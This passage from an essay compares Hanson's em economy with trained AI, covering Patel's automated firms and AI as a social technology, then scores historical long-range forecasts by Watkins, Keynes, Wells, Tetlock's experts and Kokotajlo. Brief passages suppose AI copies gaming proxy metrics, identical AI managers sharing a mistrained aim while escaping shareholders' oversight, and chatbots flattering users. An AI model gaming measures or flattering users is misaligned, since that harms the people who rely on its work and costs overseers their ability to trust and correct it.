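| Pay falls towards the cost of hardware | Cheap copying and competition | Yes, as the price of AI work |
| Many copies share the cost of training | Copying | Yes |
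| The economy doubles within months | Factories that can make workers | Yes, if AI can also do physical work |
| Most workers are short-lived copies | Copying, human sleep and fatigue | Yes, for different reasons |
| Fast workers crowd into cities | The speed of light and human reaction time | Partly |
| Old workers retire and run slowly | Ageing minds that want to go on living | Mostly not |
| Members of a clan trust one another | A shared past and human loyalty | Unknown |
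| Religion and romance continue | Inherited human habits | Perhaps as imitation |
| Attitudes become more like farmers' | Poverty acting on human minds | No |

Hanson's conclusion about pay needs fewer assumptions for trained AI than for ems. He had to argue that enough capable people would agree to be copied for low pay, whereas a developer can copy a language model without its consent. However, the income goes to the developer, so there is no worker whose standard of living could fall to subsistence.

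The developer also has to recover the cost of training. Suppose a company spends $1 billion to train a model, and each task uses 5 cents' worth of computing. If the model performs 10 billion tasks, the company must charge 15 cents for each to break even. With 100 billion tasks, 6 cents is enough. Competition could push the price down to 5 cents, and the company would then recover none of the $1 billion. Hanson's clans faced the same problem and needed contracts to stop their members from undercutting one another. A developer that keeps its model on its own computers doesn't need such contracts, but if it publishes the model, anyone can sell the model's work for little more than the cost of computing.

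Hanson applies his growth argument to every kind of human-level AI, provided it is as cheap to rent as a human worker. He predicts more change in the five years after such AI arrives than in the previous three hundred. This assumes an economy that doubles every three months, or 20 times in five years. At today's rate of one doubling every fifteen years, 20 doublings would take three centuries. But the problem of supplying enough steel, power and chips, discussed earlier, is just as serious when the workers are trained AI systems.

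Spurs are especially similar to sessions with a language model, each of which typically starts from the same trained network, deals with one task and ends. Hanson's explanation for spurs doesn't apply, though, because a model needs no sleep or leisure. A model also doesn't tire as people do, so the calculation that gave an em spur about an hour sets no limit for it. Some research finds that models become less coherent as they go on reasoning, which could also make short lives efficient, but researchers would have to measure each model to find the best length.

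The argument about distance applies only partly to trained AI. Copies in different cities would still have to wait for signals to arrive. But the figure of 15 kilometres for kilo-ems was based on how quickly people react in conversation, and programs exchanging data have no such natural standard for an acceptable delay.

Ems and trained models can both be said to retire, but the causes and results differ. Hanson argues that brains, like other complex systems, become inflexible with experience, so an em could no longer compete after a few subjective centuries. A trained model also becomes uncompetitive, but usually because its developer has made a better one. The developer can then switch it off. Unlike Hanson's retired em, the model has no savings to live on, and nobody knows whether it would want to retire at a slower speed.

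Clans are harder to judge because all the copies of one model resemble a clan but have no shared childhood or family feeling to extend to each other. Copies of a single model kept the peace in one of the simulated towns described earlier but killed each other in another, so being identical is not enough to produce trust.

Trained AI may pick up some human patterns from text instead of from a brain. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) cites experiments in which language models made choices about risk and time much like the economic agents in textbooks. Where their choices differed from the textbook, they sometimes showed the same biases as people. The models had learned from economics textbooks and from accounts of how people behave, which makes these results less surprising. The paper also warns that nobody can be sure what AI agents are really trying to achieve. A model may write convincingly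 about jealousy or prayer even if neither affects how it works.

Developers can also change a model's habits with further training, whereas Hanson assumed that em minds would allow only small tweaks. Farmer values are therefore a poor guide to what trained AI will value. A better forecast would start with what developers reward and which models customers keep buying.

In 2016, Caplan predicted on Econlib that ems and other AIs would differ only modestly in practice, because employers would choose robot-like people to copy. He also called it silly to discuss ems' love lives and religion. If he was right, the psychological conclusions were already weak for ems, so little is lost if they don't apply to trained AI.

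### Whether trained AI would have lives to describe

Hanson could describe an em's working life from the inside because an em would have a human mind. Experts disagree about whether trained AI will ever have experiences. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including philosophers, forecasters and researchers on AI and digital minds. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked only about digital minds whose lives could go at least roughly as well or as badly as a human's.

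The median respondent gave a 90 percent chance that digital minds are possible and a 73 percent chance that someone will ever create one. The estimates for creating one were 20 percent by 2030, 50 percent by 2050 and 65 percent by 2100. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who consider digital minds likely or important, so these figures may be too high.

Respondents thought brain simulations had the best chance of supporting experience in principle, but they expected machine-learning systems to get there first, the reverse of Hanson's order. Their forecast of what would follow is closer to his. Assuming that the first digital mind was a machine-learning system created by 2040, the median respondent expected digital minds to match the combined welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years. Digital minds of any kind could increase this fast because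 they can be copied cheaply.

Eighty-nine percent of respondents thought digital minds were unlikely to arrive before AGI. If they are right, machines could do most human work for some time without feeling anything. Hanson's forecasts about the price of labour could still hold in such an economy, but his claim that most ems would find their lives worth living would have no equivalent, because the machines would have no experiences to judge.

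Rights for AI systems would also affect the safety of human wealth. In the Info-Tech interview, Hanson extends his argument about retirees to AI in general, arguing that AIs that shared our institutions would leave human property alone for fear that their own would be taken next. An AI has this reason to hold back only if it owns something, so until AIs can own property, the fear restrains only their human owners. Caviola and Saad's respondents expected public support for full civil rights to remain limited even a decade after the first digital mind.

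### Patel's fully automated firms

The fullest recent use of the method on trained AI is Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like*. Patel assumes that the descendants of today's language models can do basically anything a person can, and asks how a company made entirely of them would work. He says he is not writing about emulations. He developed the essay with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, and says he is "25% sure" it roughly describes how such firms will work.

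Patel begins with copying. Google could run a million copies of an AI as good as its best engineer, or copy whole teams that had worked well together. It could also replace its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. These copies could review all code and answer every customer according to one plan. As in Hanson's wage rule, the cost of filling a job would fall to the cost of the computing it used.

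The next step is merging, which Hanson's ems mostly cannot do. A central AI that Patel calls "mega-Sundar" would send out smaller, specialised copies of itself and then absorb what they had learned. The copies might write summaries, share the numerical patterns that models use internally, or have their lessons built directly into the central model. The firm could then keep what a copy had learned after ending it, whereas a clan in Hanson's world that ends a spur loses whatever the spur learned on the job.

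Patel expects the top job to become the most expensive, because copying a good engineer would cost almost nothing, while a better decision at the top could be worth billions. He thinks it might be reasonable for Google to spend $100 billion a year on computing for mega-Sundar, which could simulate years of market changes before choosing a plan. Hanson also expects firms to spend heavily on management, but he imagines managers who run faster than their staff rather than one mind that considers thousands of plans.

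Patel predicts the size of these firms using the economist Ronald Coase's theory that companies exist because arranging every piece of work through the market is costly. The less it costs to coordinate work inside a firm, the larger the firm can grow. Identical AIs could coordinate very cheaply, so Patel expects much larger firms than today's. He doesn't think one firm must take over the whole economy, because a planner that never faces customers or competitors can lose touch with what people want. Profits and losses would still correct the firm, though more slowly than its internal planning does.

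Successful firms could also copy themselves. Today a good company cannot copy its culture, because it depends on particular people. An automated firm could copy all its workers and their working relationships, then let the copies enter different industries. Competition would then select among whole organisations as well as among products. Hanson, by contrast, expects competition to select mainly among clans, which supply workers to many firms.

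The two writers disagree most about office politics. Hanson expects members of the same clan to favour one another at work, so em firms would need strict rules against nepotism. Patel says his firm would have no conflicts between managers and staff, because every copy would work for the company's profit. This assumes that training has given the central model exactly that aim, and *An Economy of AI Agents* gives reason to doubt that assumption. If training has not, 30,000 identical managers could all pursue the same wrong aim, and none would be likely to object. Patel does expect a worse conflict between the AIs running a firm, which would know everything about it, and the shareholders, who would know almost nothing.

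Patel's stated confidence is close to that of Hanson, who expected his analysis to be useful in at least 30 percent of situations if its assumptions held. But Patel's test was whether his description would be roughly right, which is harder to pass because a description can be useful without being roughly right.

### AI as a social technology

Farrell once valued *The Age of Em* for widening readers' sense of what could happen. But in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, he and Cosma Shalizi argue that non-fiction about AGI is more likely to mislead intelligent readers than to guide public decisions. In their view, writers in this genre attach an idea from 1990s science fiction to language models and greatly simplify the institutions that AI will supposedly transform.

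Farrell and Shalizi prefer to treat AI as a social technology, a systematic way of reorganising relationships among people. Markets and bureaucracies are older examples. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, by Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, had already compared large models to writing, print and internet search, which also let people use information that others have created. On this view, a language model connects its users with the millions of people whose writing it learned from.

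All such technologies simplify the world, and the simplification helps some people more than others. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. But the owners of grain elevators could mix good grain with poor until the blend just reached a higher grade, and keep the difference in price. Farmers felt cheated but found it hard to explain how. Farrell and Shalizi expect similar but worse disputes over AI, because even experts often cannot tell what information a model has discarded.

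Farrell and Shalizi's strongest argument is about central control in government, but it also applies to Patel's firms. They argue that officials at every level have to choose between goals that nobody can measure on one scale. Officials in an American work programme in the first half of the twentieth century, for example, had to choose between stimulating the economy and helping the unemployed immediately. More computing power cannot determine how much of one goal is worth giving up for the other. Enthusiasts overlook these choices when they assume that a bureaucracy exists to carry out its leader's orders, and that AI would do this without the usual distortion.

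Subordinates would also adapt. When China's leaders judged provincial officials by economic growth, the officials manipulated the figures. If leaders relied on AI summaries instead, officials could write their documents to make the summaries flattering. A model trained to do well on average also tends to do worse in rare situations, which are often the ones a leader most needs to hear about.

Patel's firm avoids some of these problems. It has no human subordinates trying to protect their careers, and it has a common measure, profit, that a government lacks. But profit often arrives years after a decision, so a central AI would have to use quicker measures. Its copies might learn to score well on those without helping the company. Automated management should therefore work best in businesses where results come quickly and are easy to count.

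Farrell and Shalizi admit that their comparison with AGI writing is unfair, because a complicated description is almost certain to be more accurate than a simple argument, though often less useful. Their approach also becomes harder to apply as AI does more work on its own, because such AI, unlike a library, could compete with its users for jobs. The essay doesn't show why wages would stay high if copies of an AI could do the same work for the cost of computing.

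Economists can study that question without guessing what AI minds are like. In *Human life in a post AGI world*, Cowen applies ordinary economics to the people. He expects many jobs to keep requiring humans and total leisure to increase eventually. For now, he says, AI has made him busier because the reward for extra work has become so large. He thinks an 18-year-old would feel even more pressure not to fall behind.

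## How earlier forecasts of distant societies turned out

Nobody can yet check Hanson's forecasts about ems or Patel's about automated firms. But people have written about distant societies for well over a century, and many of the dates they chose have passed. Hanson cites several old forecasts as evidence that such work can succeed.

### The evidence Hanson offers

Hanson's simplest example is the falling cost of batteries and solar cells. In a passage that Slate Star Codex quotes, he says these costs follow a power law, falling by about the same percentage each time total production doubles. That makes them fairly easy to forecast, but each forecast is a single number.

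Hanson also cites a 2013 study by Charbonneau and others of a thousand forecasts of when technology milestones would be reached. He reports that the forecasts beat chance even 10 to 25 years ahead, and that the milestones tended to arrive a few years earlier than forecast. A less encouraging article from the same year, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* by Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, found that accuracy fell as the time horizon grew, and that events were as likely to come late as early. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

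His third example is *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Anthony Wiener and Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had co-founded the Hudson Institute. It lists 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts grade each innovation on a five-point scale from "What were they thinking?" to "Bingo", and counted it as correct if its average grade was at least "Okay".

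Hanson summarises the result as 80 percent correct for computers and communication and 50 percent for other technology. The second figure is too high. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016) reports that the experts accepted about 45 percent of the whole list, so if the computer and communication forecasts scored 80 percent, the rest must average less than 45 percent. If 15 of the 100 items were about computers and communication, for example, the others would average 39 percent.

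The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and widespread use of computers in business. The worst included human hibernation for months at a time and mining with nuclear explosives. The economist John Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, thought the errors came from projecting the pace of change of the mid-1960s forward. Doing so would have led forecasters to expect too much from new materials, transport, medicines and ways of living, and too little only from electronics.

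Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates. Muehlhauser considered whether they meant something weaker, but a second list in the book makes this unlikely. They gave the 25 "less likely" innovations on that list odds of up to five to one in favour, or 83 percent, so they must have thought the main list was likelier than that.

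The book also contains scenarios for whole societies, which Kahn and Wiener defended much as Hanson defends his baseline. They said a "surprise-free projection" might have less than a 1% chance of coming true and still be more likely than any of 999 alternatives. Albright's experts graded the book's list of inventions but not these scenarios, so the score Hanson cites doesn't measure the accuracy of the kind of forecast he makes.

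Hanson cites Xanadu, a project to build a worldwide system of linked documents, where he worked from 1984 to 1993. He says its members, who had thought hard about what such a system would be for, correctly anticipated many key features of the web. But this is a participant's recollection, and Xanadu's designers also planned features that the web never adopted, such as links that work in both directions.

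### Watkins and the year 2000

In December 1900, the writer John Elfreth Watkins published 28 predictions for the next hundred years in the Ladies' Home Journal. Hanson says Watkins forecast many basic features of society well. Watkins said he had asked leading scientists and scholars about their own fields and copied down their answers, so the article is closer to a survey of experts than to one person's analysis.

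Alexander went through Watkins's 28 entries for Slate Star Codex and judged only eight predictions even somewhat correct. A BBC News article was headlined *Ten 100-year predictions that came true*. The two counts can differ because most of the entries contain several claims. In one entry, Watkins predicted that Americans would be one or two inches taller, and Alexander gave him credit for that. In the same entry, Watkins also predicted that they would live for fifty years, that building city houses in blocks would be illegal, and that a trip to the office would cost a penny.

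Another entry puts the population of "America and its possessions" at 350 to 500 million. The United States had about 281 million people in 2000, fewer than forecast, but Watkins also expected Nicaragua, Mexico and many other republics to join the Union. Adding Mexico alone would have brought the total within his range, so a scorer could count the population and expansion forecasts as one mistake or two.

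Watkins's best forecasts were about communication. He expected colour photographs to be sent across the world within an hour, and telephone calls to China to be as easy as calls from New York to Brooklyn. His transport forecasts were poor. He thought airships would never compete with ships for passengers and that the fastest way to England would be a two-day voyage. He pictured social life as almost unchanged, with a husband in mid-Atlantic telephoning his wife in her boudoir in Chicago.

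Watkins wrongly expected English to drop the letters C, X and Q because they were unnecessary. Alexander compares this reasoning with Hanson's expectation that competition will lead ems to efficient institutions. But an alphabet faces little competition, and everyone would have to change it together.

Alexander's main complaint is that Watkins's forecast is the only one of Hanson's examples with a scope remotely like that of *The Age of Em*. The other forecasters looked 10 to 30 years ahead, and most of their predictions were simple numbers. Even Watkins mostly predicted that people would get technologies slightly beyond those of his own time. He rarely asked what else would change as a result, which is Hanson's method. Economists have tried to predict such effects more often.

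### Ricardo on machinery

David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, at first thought machines would benefit everyone by making goods cheaper. He changed his mind in a chapter he added to *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1821. In his example, a manufacturer spends £13,000 a year on employing workers. One year he has half of them build a machine, and he ends the year with a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500. After taking his usual profit of £2,000, he has £5,500 left to employ workers the next year. He is as rich as before, but he can hire fewer than half as many people.

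In an interview with Patel, the economist Alex Imas said Ricardo was right that machines would take over the jobs he could see. Yet in 2026 the share of Americans of prime working age with jobs was higher than at any time except a peak in 2000. Ricardo did not foresee that automated goods would become cheap and that people would spend the money they saved on services that employed other people.

The example also assumes that the machine arrives suddenly and that the manufacturer pays for it with money that would have gone to workers. Ricardo himself noted that inventions usually come gradually and that new savings pay for most of them, so they need not reduce what employers spend on labour. His logic was valid, but its assumptions mostly did not hold. He may have looked right for some time, since economic historians estimate that British wages lagged well behind output until about 1840.

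Ricardo's failure is only weak evidence against Hanson's forecast of low wages. Displaced workers found new jobs because there was plenty of work that machines could not do, but an em could do the new jobs too. Imas instead takes the failure as a reason for economists not to put much trust in their individual forecasts. He would rather start from a possible outcome, such as wages falling to zero as a share of income, and work out what would have to be true for it to happen. That would show which data to collect now.

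### Keynes and the 15-hour week

In 1930 John Maynard Keynes predicted that in a hundred years living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher and people would work about 15 hours a week. *The 15-Hour Week* (Crafts, 2022) checked both forecasts against British data.

Keynes's first prediction, that incomes would rise four to eight times in a century, has done well so far. By 2011 British income per person was a little over five times its 1931 level, with 19 years still to go. Avenir Suisse puts the increase in Switzerland since 1930 at about sixfold. The predicted range was wide, and it required growth of only 1.4 to 2.1 percent a year, so Keynes had to assume little more than that normal growth would continue despite the Depression.

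Keynes's second forecast, about working hours, was wrong. British men worked an average of 48 hours a week in 1931 and about 35 in 2011, counting holidays, which is less than half the fall he expected.

As The Roots of Progress points out, Keynes thought people would want to work 15 hours a week because they would feel lost with nothing to do, not because they would need to work that much to produce enough. His mistake was to assume that most people's material needs were limited and that they would choose leisure once they had met them.

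When hourly pay rises, people can afford more time off, which economists call the income effect. But each hour off also costs them more in lost pay, which is the substitution effect. Keynes expected the income effect to be much stronger. As a rough calculation, if income rose fivefold while the working week fell from 48 hours to 35, an hour of work produced nearly seven times as much. Someone working 15 hours a week in 2011 could then have earned about twice the income of 1931. Most people preferred five times the income and a 35-hour week. On these figures, Keynes's forecasts for income and hours could not both have been right in Britain by 2011, because a 15-hour week would have kept income well below the range he predicted.

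Economists agree less about why extra income kept its appeal. *Revisiting Keynes* (Pecchi and Piga, 2008) collected answers from leading economists. Some thought that new products or advertising kept creating new wants. Others thought people wanted to keep up with their neighbours, which nobody manages for long. A review published by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics gives further explanations from the economist Bibow. Work may have become more enjoyable, hobbies may have become more expensive, and inequality may have left many people's basic needs unmet.

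Crafts shows that the verdict on Keynes's forecast also depends on how one measures leisure. The forecast implied that men would have 52 percent more time each week for leisure and housework, but by 2011 they had only 20 percent more. Over a whole lifetime, however, a 20-year-old man in 2011 could expect 58 percent more of this time than one in 1931, which Crafts estimates is more than Keynes would have predicted. Most of the lifetime gain came in retirement, because older people were living much longer than experts in the 1930s had thought possible. The two results are connected, since people who expect a long retirement have to keep working to save for it.

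Keynes correctly predicted income growth by extending a trend, but he wrongly guessed how people would behave at an income nobody had yet experienced. Hanson's forecast that ems (emulated human brains) would work long hours is safer than Keynes's forecast that people would work short ones, because it depends on competition between workers rather than on what most of them would like.

### Wells and Bell

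H. G. Wells came closer to Hanson's method than anyone Hanson cites. In *Anticipations* (1901), he began with motor vehicles and went on to predict wider social changes. He expected faster travel to let cities spread until a Londoner could live almost anywhere in southern England. He also expected machinery to create a new class of engineers and other trained people, who would eventually push aside democratic politicians and found a "New Republic" with its own morality.

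The first steps of Wells's forecast were right. He expected cars to spread cities out and to get special roads, and both happened. He was too cautious about some other machines. Two years before the Wright brothers flew, he predicted that a successful aeroplane would probably fly before 1950, and he could not imagine a submarine doing much except suffocating its crew.

Wells's forecast became much less accurate the further he reasoned from the car, as one would expect from any long chain of uncertain steps. Engineers did not replace elected governments in the rich democracies. Wells also expected his new rulers to prevent people they considered unfit from having children, and to kill some of them. Someone scoring the forecast in 1935 might have given him some credit for this, because several countries had introduced forced sterilisation by then, but after 1945 most educated people came to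 regard such ideas with horror.

The sociologist Daniel Bell thought that better methods could prevent such failures. In his introduction to *The Year 2000*, which Muehlhauser quotes, he complained that earlier prophets had no notion of "how a society hangs together". In his own forecast, *The Coming of Post-Industrial Society* (1973), Bell expected services to keep replacing manufacturing as the main source of jobs, and scientific and technical workers to become much more important. Both happened, though both trends were well under way when he wrote.

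Bell understood what kind of work would matter, but he was less successful at predicting institutions. He expected universities and research institutes to become central to society, and corporations to come under more public control. Within ten years, the American and British governments were removing controls on business. Bell also did not foresee that the companies that made the most of the new knowledge would become some of the most valuable in the world.

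### Hundreds of forecasts at once

Judging forecasters by a few famous books makes them seem more accurate than they usually are, because the books people remember are not typical. The Saturday Evening Post (2011), whose sister magazine had printed Watkins's article, said that most new-year predictions are soon forgotten but that Watkins deserved to be remembered.

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) covers 769 forecasts that analysts extracted from 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000, all looking at least ten years ahead. The analysts could check 435 of them. They counted a forecast as successful if the event happened close enough to the predicted date, with an allowed error of 30 percent of the forecast period. For example, an event predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003.

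| Subject | Forecasts checked | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 135 | 41% |
| Natural resources | 25 | 40% |
| Technology | 128 | 37% |
| Energy | 32 | 31% |
| Environment | 24 | 29% |
| Economy | 91 | 19% |

Population forecasts probably do best because most of the people who will be alive in twenty years have already been born. A 1980 report predicted a world population of 6.35 billion in 2000, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. Economic forecasts do worst. Keynes's economic forecast succeeded, but he gave a range whose top was twice its bottom, while many of the forecasters in this study gave exact figures, such as average world growth of 3.5 percent a year. Most of the study's economic forecasts also came from scenarios, which did worse across the whole study than projections of measured trends.

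Forecasts for more than twenty years ahead succeeded about as often as forecasts for ten years ahead, at 36 and 34 percent. This may be because the scoring rule allows a wider margin for longer forecasts. A ten-year forecast passes if the event happens within three years of the predicted date, and a thirty-year forecast passes if it happens within nine. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 would pass, because it reached that level in about 2005.

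*The Year 2000* scored 12 out of 32 in this study, or 38 percent. That is fairly close to the 45 percent from Albright's experts, although the two groups applied different rules to different selections from the book. The book is near the average of about 35 percent in Mullins's table, though Hanson called it particularly accurate.

None of the six subjects covers attitudes, so there is no comparable score for forecasts about what people will value. Individual cases are not encouraging. About 10 percent of married British women had jobs in both 1901 and 1931, and extrapolating from those figures would have missed the rise to 49 percent by 1971. Crafts thinks Keynes would have expected even the 10 percent to disappear as families grew richer. Hanson's forecast that ems would think more like farmers is also about attitudes, and almost nobody has measured how well such forecasts turn out.

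### Who does the scoring

Many forecasts are worded too vaguely to score fairly. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) gives an example from a 1964 report, in which forecasters expected a central store of data "with wide access" to be in use between 1971 and 1991. This came true early if wide access means thousands of people, but decades later if it means billions. The 1964 report also predicted that soldiers would carry a light rocket weapon by 1984, which puzzled the analysts working on Mullins's study because armies had used the bazooka since 1942.

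Forecasters also tend to score their own predictions more generously. The futurist Andy Hines reports on his blog Hinesight that he and his colleagues were about 67 percent accurate, and that the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78 percent for his own predictions, with only 3 percent wrong. Hines then reread Albright's article and found it sobering. The scores aren't strictly comparable because the forecasts were different, but the independent judges gave the lowest one.

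An accuracy percentage also means little unless the reader knows how difficult the forecasts were. Someone who predicts that the world will still have more than five billion people in ten years will be right, but deserves no credit. Muehlhauser wanted to compare old forecasts with what a simple method or a poll of educated people would have predicted at the time, but could rarely find such a comparison. Mullins's attempt to show that the forecasts beat random guesses did not convince him. He concluded that he could learn little from decades of long-range forecasting, because few forecasters had said how confident they were or planned for anyone to check their forecasts.

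### Experts after 25 years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by asking precise questions and waiting for the outcomes. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports on forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. One set of questions was about which countries would declare and test nuclear weapons, and another was about which countries' borders would change. Tetlock's team chose these slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance.

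They scored each answer by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 90 percent forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. The last column below shows the approximate score of a person who knew how common such events would be but gave every country the same chance.

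| Subject | Specialists | Other forecasters | Same chance for every country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.08 |
| Borders | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.13 |

Both groups did better than that imaginary person, which is good evidence that people can predict some things decades ahead. Specialists were clearly better at forecasting nuclear weapons but not borders. Errors about borders also grew two and a half times faster than errors about nuclear weapons as forecasts looked further ahead. A government needs years of visible work to build a bomb, and an expert can recognise the signs, whereas a border can change because a state suddenly collapses.

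The study was small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, who spent only an hour or so on each set of questions. Tetlock and colleagues also tested how far the results depended on luck by rescoring the answers as if history had gone differently. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

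These were yes-or-no questions about existing countries. Hanson's task is harder because he must describe institutions that do not exist yet. But some of his forecasts resemble the nuclear questions more than the border questions. The cost of em hardware and the speed of signals depend on a few known causes that change slowly, whereas a law against human owners could pass in a day.

### A 2021 essay about 2026

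Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on the scenario *AI 2027*, wrote the essay *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021. He started from the AI systems of the time, imagined the most plausible next year, and repeated this until he reached 2026. He reviewed the results with an interviewer in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier 2026).

Kokotajlo got most of the technology right. More than a year before ChatGPT, he described chatbots that would write notes to themselves before answering, and "bureaucracies" in which several AIs would check each other's work. Developers now call these chain of thought and agent frameworks. He expected AI assistants to become useful in 2026. He also foresaw American limits on chip sales to China, though he put them in 2024 and they came in 2022. He was too optimistic about new chip factories, and expected a shortage to ease when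 it got worse.

Kokotajlo's largest mistakes were about society. He predicted much more AI propaganda and censorship, which would divide people so sharply that liberals and conservatives would use separate sets of technology by 2026. He now thinks he was probably wrong. In 2021 many technology companies seemed to be siding with the left on what users could post, and he assumed they would continue. Instead, doing so became unfashionable, and some of the companies moved towards Donald Trump.

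He got the technology right by asking what engineers would obviously do next. For the political forecast, he had to know how company leaders would respond to an election and to one another, and there was no obvious next step. Wells's book shows the same difference between technological and political forecasts over a century, so the weakness of the political forecasts does not come only from looking far ahead.

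Kokotajlo was one of the two judges, so the scoring was friendly, and he admits that some predictions were too vague to score. One reader of the interview argued that even the propaganda forecast had come true in a less visible form, through chatbots that flatter their users and systems that choose what people see. The essay gives no figures that could show whether that reader is right.

Kokotajlo suggests measuring how far ahead a forecast looks by how many technological revolutions it spans, as well as how many years. His 2021 essay covered five years and the steps from programs that predict text to agents that act for their users. *AI 2027* covers less time but more steps, so he expects it to be harder to get right. By this measure, *The Age of Em* looks further ahead than Watkins did, even if ems arrive within a century, because the Americans Watkins described were still ordinary people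 with improved technology, such as better telephones.
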